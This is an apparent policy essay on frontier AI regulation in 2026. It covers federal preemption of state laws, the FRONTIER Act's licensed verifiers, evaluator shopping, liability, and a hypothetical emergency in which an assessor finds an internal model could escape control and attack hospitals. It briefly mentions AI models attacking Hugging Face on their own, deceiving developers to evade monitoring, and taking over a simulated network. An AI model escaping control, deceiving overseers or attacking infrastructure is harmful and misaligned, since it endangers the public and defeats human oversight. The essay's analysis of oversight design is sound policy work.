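Congress has spent longer debating whether to override state AI laws than what should replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that had them. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues reported in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that governors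 of both parties objected.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models. Labour unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours. Bullock praised its safety rules but thought the ban on state laws made the whole draft harmful. Courts often look at what a law does, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once held that California's ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children might similarly count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

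The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, covering only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets. The bill forbids states to enforce "new substantive obligations", so California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new. The sponsors would do better to name the three states' laws in the bill.

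States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations. They could also enforce general laws, such as those California's case against OpenAI is based on. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive as well, since it falls outside the three subjects. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection.

If a federal law replaced state laws, the main loss would be the states' ability to go further, as Illinois did with its compulsory audit, while Congress has yet to pass a law of this kind. Supporters of a national law reply that conflicting state rules burden companies and that states can't run a complicated auditing system for companies based elsewhere. Bullock accepts the second point and would trade the three state laws for equally specific federal ones.

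Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require a report within 24 but couldn't allow a week. Amodei's November outline takes this approach and would also leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. In June, Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

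### Burdens on newcomers and weak tests

Regulation can protect established companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem. Newcomers wouldn't have to hire an IVO, and if one charged a very large developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, the cost over three years would be at most 0.6 per cent of what the developer had spent on AI.

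The tiers also leave a gap because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that spent $5 billion on AI but earned almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering companies with either high revenue or high spending. Established companies could still benefit by influencing the standards, since the bill directs developers to incorporate widely accepted industry approaches into their frameworks.

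Delay may harm developers more than paperwork does. A 90-day suspension could ruin a product launch even if the alleged danger turned out to be minor. The right to a hearing and the duty to lift an order once the danger has passed would limit the damage, but nobody would compensate the developer for lost sales.

The objection that nobody can yet do the assessments well enough is harder to answer. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models case by case will fail because scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They say companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

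The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage of evaluators by starting the IVO duty a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on work. But the Under Secretary must first find that the applicant's methods are adequate to ensure acceptable risk. The Under Secretary might conclude that no applicant's methods are good enough yet, in which case the duty would not start, or might give in to pressure to start it and approve methods that don't work. Congress could avoid this choice by asking the first IVOs to report how uncertain their conclusions are, without certifying that a model is acceptable.

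### Those who want a ban

Some legislators think assessment is the wrong remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. If a model could permanently escape human control, weighing its benefits against its risks would do little to reassure people who never agreed to take that risk.

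Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. A ban on American companies alone would stop the companies that Sanders and Casar consider closest to the danger, but it wouldn't stop anyone in China. Amodei proposes tightening controls on chip exports to China, which would give American companies more time to be careful.

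A ban would also need assessments. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Someone would have to decide which tests show that a model can do this, and judge before training whether a planned model might pass them. The dispute is therefore mainly about where to set the limit and who should bear the burden of proof.

### The president's preference for self-policing

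President Trump rejects most of these proposals. In September he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He praised self-policing when he signed the White House accord that month.

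Voluntary controls are quicker to change than a statute and spare companies from rules that turn out to be pointless. But Amodei, who welcomed the accord, argues that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its commitments. The administration also weakened the case for leaving the matter to companies when it used an export law against Fable 5 in June.

### Congress after the November elections

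In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a House vote in December. The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

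Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps to build its successors. These changes bring the bill closer to Amodei's outline and would answer the main objection to how it treats the states, but they could lose it Republican support.

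The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January if it doesn't pass before then, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. House Democrats haven't settled who would handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with members from both parties, plans to help write and advance bills.

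Democrats can't pass a federal duty alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. That is 11 more senators and about 30 more representatives than the Democrats will have.

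## Which institutions should hold the duty

The laws in force and the bills in Congress assign five jobs to different institutions: setting the standard, assessing the model, checking the assessment, deciding whether to go ahead, and punishing failures. Under SB 53 the developer does most of this itself, while the FRONTIER Act would add licensed private verifiers and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department do the testing. No single institution suits all five jobs, because the people who know a model best usually work for its developer, and the institutions with legal power are often slow or lack technical skill.

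| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to models | Independence from developers | Legal power | Speed | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its board | Highest | Complete | None | Can stop its own model | Minutes | Low |
| Licensed private verifier | High, but few exist | By contract or by law | Depends on who pays | Can only report | Days | Indirect, through its licence |
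| CAISI or the AI Office | High, but few staff | By agreement in the US, by law in the EU | Fairly high | None for CAISI; orders and fines in the EU | Weeks or months | Through elected governments |
| Security or energy agency | High on weapons and cyberattacks | By agreement now | High | Depends on the statute | Fast in a crisis | Low, because of secrecy |
| State office | Low so far | Sees what developers report | High | Small | Slow | Through state government |
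| Courts and attorneys general | Rely on experts | Through lawsuits | High | Orders, penalties and damages | Hours in an emergency, otherwise years | High |

A statute could change some of these ratings quickly. Congress could give CAISI a right of access in one sentence, but a state emergency office would need years to build a team of AI specialists.

### Setting the standard

Setting a standard involves deciding how much danger the public should accept and working out how to measure it. Developers have no special claim to decide what the public should accept, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a problem even if Amodei is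 sincere, because another executive with the same incentives may not be.

In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). OpenAI agrees in principle and wrote in its June blueprint that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government needs its own experts to set standards, or it will just approve whatever companies propose.

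Measurement is harder to take away from developers, who know the most about it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its test methods with the companies it would test. That would be quick, but an agency that keeps revising its methods is always open to influence from the companies that understand them best. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons before adopting it. The institute notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out.

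The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require that process for the minimum rules on safety frameworks. But each private verifier would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether those tests were adequate. Some variety makes sense while nobody knows which tests are best. It also means the same model could pass with one verifier and fail with another, so the government should set one acceptable level of risk for everyone.

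### Assessing the model

The developer should assess its model first, because it can test the model during training and has to understand it to fix it. A law can also hold someone inside the company accountable for the result. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that each developer name the executive responsible for its safety framework and certify every year that the company has followed that framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation.

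Developers are less able to test for weapons risks because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and Biometric Update reports that some of its tests would be classified under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The NSA has similar advantages in cyber operations. However, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the government lacks guaranteed access to models, the newest test methods and the developers' talent. Agencies would also need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. The government could start by adding its own secret tests, without repeating all of the developer's.

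### The case for private verifiers

Someone independent then has to check the developer's work. The main argument for giving this job to several private bodies is that people are still inventing the tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies, which developers could choose to join. One body might rely on red-teaming and another on constant monitoring, and experience would show which worked better. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

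A developer that met the standard of care set by its chosen body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This would give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but people harmed by the misuse could no longer sue the only party likely to have money. The protection wouldn't clearly cover an attack that a model carried out on its own, such as the one on Hugging Face, because no customer misused the model.

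Ball would have private bodies examine whole companies, since developers change their models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

The idea dates to at least April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects the FRONTIER Act to create such a market. King thinks it would attract former AI company engineers, people from the insurance industry and staff from government safety institutes. Private bodies can also pay salaries that a government agency can't, as INPO did for its nuclear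 inspectors.

### Who pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose its own verifier. King argues that competition would reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But a verifier may be slow and expensive because it is thorough. Competition usually improves a service when the customer wants it done well, and here the customer is the developer, which wants a favourable report, rather than the public, which needs an accurate one.

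A verifier's reputation might not reveal its leniency for years. Suppose a careless verifier approves five developers, and each then has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is:

0.99^50 ≈ 61 per cent

The careless verifier would therefore probably have a spotless record after a decade. It would also have few clients. If five developers divided their business among three verifiers, each verifier would have one or two clients and could lose half its income or more by issuing an honest but unwelcome report.

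The bill contains some protections. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to see whether it reproduced a verifier's findings, which would expose leniency sooner than a disaster would. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

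However, the bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without some protection, few firms would risk being sued for a trillion-dollar disaster. But immunity this broad would also cover ordinary carelessness, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

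Anthropic calls the search for a lenient assessor "evaluator shopping". Its June framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. King values competition for customers, which random assignment would end. Evaluators could compete for good ratings instead, and that is closer to what the public needs.

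Anthropic's draft bill was weaker on this point. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, who called licensing the bare minimum and expects that without it auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, later replied that the company was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping.

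### The case for and against a government assessor

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five companies to examine, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The record of Britain's AISI supports part of this argument, since it has attracted enough expertise to build the Zero Energy test and publish unwelcome results. Anthropic also wants the government to develop the ability to assess developers, and says a public assessor could eventually replace private ones.

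Staffing is the most practical objection. Suppose an agency has two teams and each takes four weeks to test a model. Together they can test 26 models a year. If five developers each release a model every two months, the agency would have 30 to test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so at least four models a year would go out without a finished review. Removing the deadline would make developers wait for an understaffed agency. Congress could charge developers enough to pay for a third team, or let developers release a model to only a small group of customers if its review is late, until the agency finishes.

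CAISI's funding is uncertain. King says Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, but that the FRONTIER Act gives it no role. King wants Congress to fund CAISI as an expert in measurement and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. CAISI's staff could then report inconvenient results more easily, because they wouldn't have to defend the decisions that followed.

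Political direction is harder to prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers, and the bill doesn't mention Senate confirmation. The Secretary would also have the final say on emergency orders. Commerce also promotes American industry, and Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha rejected a similar double role for North Sea oil.

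The Fable 5 shutdown, which Commerce ordered while Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon, showed how this could go wrong. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Commerce negotiated the terms for lifting the order in private, so the next developer can't tell what the government will expect. A White House official defended the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

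Giving the job to a security agency would add expertise but also increase secrecy. The agency can reasonably withhold the details of a biological weapons test, but it should publish the kind of danger it tested for, the model's result and what happened as a result, so that developers can challenge mistakes and voters can see favouritism.

State offices are independent of the federal government, but California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services have little experience testing AI models. They can still receive the reports too, so that if the Secretary of Commerce ignored a warning for political reasons, a state official could object.

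As long as there are only about five frontier developers, the government should run the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, where its classified knowledge matters most. Private verifiers could examine the rest of a company's risk management if someone other than the company assigns them. Using both would cost more, but a lenient verifier and a politically controlled agency are unlikely to miss the same things.

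### Deciding whether to go ahead

The developer has to make most decisions, because officials can't approve every small change to a model. The developer can also switch a model off within minutes in an emergency. But its directors answer mainly to shareholders, so someone outside the company needs the power to overrule them when many people could die.

That power could belong to an official or a judge. Judges are harder for a president to direct and usually publish their reasons, but they know less about AI than the specialists on either side. Cimino defends Anthropic's preference for a judge by comparing it with workplace safety, where the government can ask a court for an order to stop an urgent danger. Thezvi adds that a judge can grant such an order without first notifying the employer, but argues that losing control of a model might be irreversible, so AI needs a faster process in which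 the government stops the model first and argues about it later.

The other safeguard in Anthropic's June framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish a company. But if the evaluator was wrong or lenient and the developer agreed with it, the agency might be unable to act even when its own classified tests showed a serious danger.

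A better compromise in the same framework is to let the agency impose a temporary order that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it. The government could then act within hours, and a mistaken or malicious order wouldn't last long.

### Punishment and liability

Attorneys general and courts already punish companies and don't have to wait for an AI statute. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, thezvi reports. Most state attorneys general are elected, which makes them accountable but also political. In November, Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

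People who suffer harm can also sue. In a negligence case, they generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused the harm. Negligence law can cover harms that the catastrophic risk laws leave out, such as a cyberattack that costs a hospital $20 million. Liability also gives the company a reason to fix problems that no regulator knows about.

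Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $5 billion a year would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10 billion of damage a year, but it would save the developer at most $2 billion a year in expected liability, so the developer would lose money by buying it.

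- Expected loss to everyone: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to the company: 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

Society would gain from the safeguard, but a company that cared only about its own losses wouldn't buy it. Proving causation is another obstacle, because if an attacker used models from several developers, each could argue that the others' models would have been enough for the attack.

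Risk assessment duties and liability can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A published assessment gives victims evidence of what the company knew, while the threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to do more than the minimum. Anthropic's framework, like Amodei's November outline, would therefore keep companies liable even if they followed the federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability is what would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint real consequences, though the blueprint reduces liability to a single principle.

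Ball's scheme would protect companies from lawsuits if they accepted checks. That might be worthwhile if it persuaded them to accept strict checks that Congress couldn't pass into law. Once the checks are compulsory, the public has little reason to offer this protection in return.

Some senators want officials to enforce a duty of care before anyone gets hurt. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they have debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Department would then need staff who could judge whether the proof was adequate.

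### A warning on a Friday afternoon

An imaginary emergency shows how these arrangements would work. Heron's developer has trained a successor with more than 10^26 operations and uses it for internal research but hasn't released it. At 3 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, an outside assessor concludes that the model could escape the company's control within days and attack hospitals and power networks. No escape or attack has happened yet. The company's executives disagree and want to keep the model running over the weekend.

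#### European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places its duties on the developer, so an outside assessor doesn't have to warn the AI Office, and a confidentiality agreement may discourage it from doing so. The code of practice's deadlines of two to 15 days apply to serious incidents, not to warnings. Even after an incident, a company may be unsure whether it has to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty was unclear.

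If someone does alert the AI Office, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk. But the company could reply that the Act doesn't cover a model it has never sold. OpenAI and Anthropic may make this argument about their July incidents. The Commission's power to remove a model from the European market wouldn't help, because this model isn't on the market. The EU has the strongest regulator of the four examples, but it might need the whole weekend to determine whether it has authority over the model.

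#### California

SB 53 covers internal use but doesn't require the developer to use an outside assessor or obey one. The company must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The danger the assessor found may not count as an incident, since nobody has been hurt, though it might if the model had already deceived the company to evade monitoring. Otherwise, the state might not learn of the finding until the company's next summary of risks from internal use, up to three months later.

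An employee who works on these risks could warn the authorities on Friday evening and have legal protection from retaliation. That protection covers employees, so the outside assessor probably couldn't rely on it. The Office of Emergency Services can receive the warning but can't order the company to stop. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had promised in its framework to suspend such a model. SB 53 doesn't provide a way to stop the company quickly, but the attorney general might be able to do so by asking a judge for an urgent order under general laws like those in the OpenAI lawsuit.

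#### The FRONTIER Act

The developer is large enough to need a licensed verifier, and the assessor is that verifier. The assessor must refer the danger to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and by 3 p.m. on Monday at the latest. If the assessor calls on Friday evening, the Secretary can sign a provisional order that night without hearing from the company, as long as the Secretary explains in writing why there was no time. The order takes effect when the company receives it, and it can stop all use of the model or only certain uses, such as research agents connected to the internet. No court can suspend the order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the company argues that the law is unconstitutional.

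If everyone acts quickly, the model could be switched off by midnight. But the bill doesn't give the Secretary a deadline or require the company to pause while it waits. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, so a similar model could do that four times before the assessor's 72 hours ran out. If the Secretary decided not to act, no other federal agency could stop the model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. A state attorney general who had chosen to receive such referrals could still go to court under general state law.

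A smaller developer might face even less oversight. A company that was large but not very large would have only a yearly auditor with no duty to report an imminent danger to anyone.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

The evaluator again has 72 hours, but CNA reports that the period starts when the assessment is complete. An evaluator that reached an alarming conclusion halfway through a month's work might not have to tell Commerce until the following month. If it finished at 6 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and called at once, Commerce would still have to ask a federal judge there to halt the model.

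Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, also quoted by thezvi, says Commerce would first have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer. Judges can hear urgent cases at weekends, but officials might need days to prepare such a case. Published accounts of the draft mention no deadline for Commerce or the judge, and no duty on the developer to pause.

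The danger must also meet the draft's threshold for casualties or damage. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed caused that much harm. Such an incident could still have qualified because the test concerns future harm, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that something unprecedented was about to happen.

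Other ways to suspend a model might be closed. According to CNA, the draft forbids any other federal agency or officer to suspend one, and Calvin reads it as stopping state courts too. Cimino says the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers intact, and that Anthropic will revise the part on state law. If the two accounts of the federal powers can't both be right, a developer's lawyers would have a good argument against a suspension by another federal agency.

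#### Stopping the model while officials decide

Commerce has already moved faster than any of these texts requires. When it acted against Fable 5 on a Friday in June, it reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. But an order barring only foreign nationals would let the developer's American employees keep using an internal model.

All four arrangements leave the model running while somebody decides what to do. A statute could instead require the company to suspend the model as soon as a licensed assessor reports an imminent danger. The suspension would end after 72 hours unless an official extended it, and a court could review any extension. An official would therefore have to be on duty at weekends. If the assessor was wrong, the company would lose three days of work with one model. This would give private assessors considerable power, so they would need to be independent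 of both the developer and its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. Such evaluators would be well placed to notice an imminent danger early.
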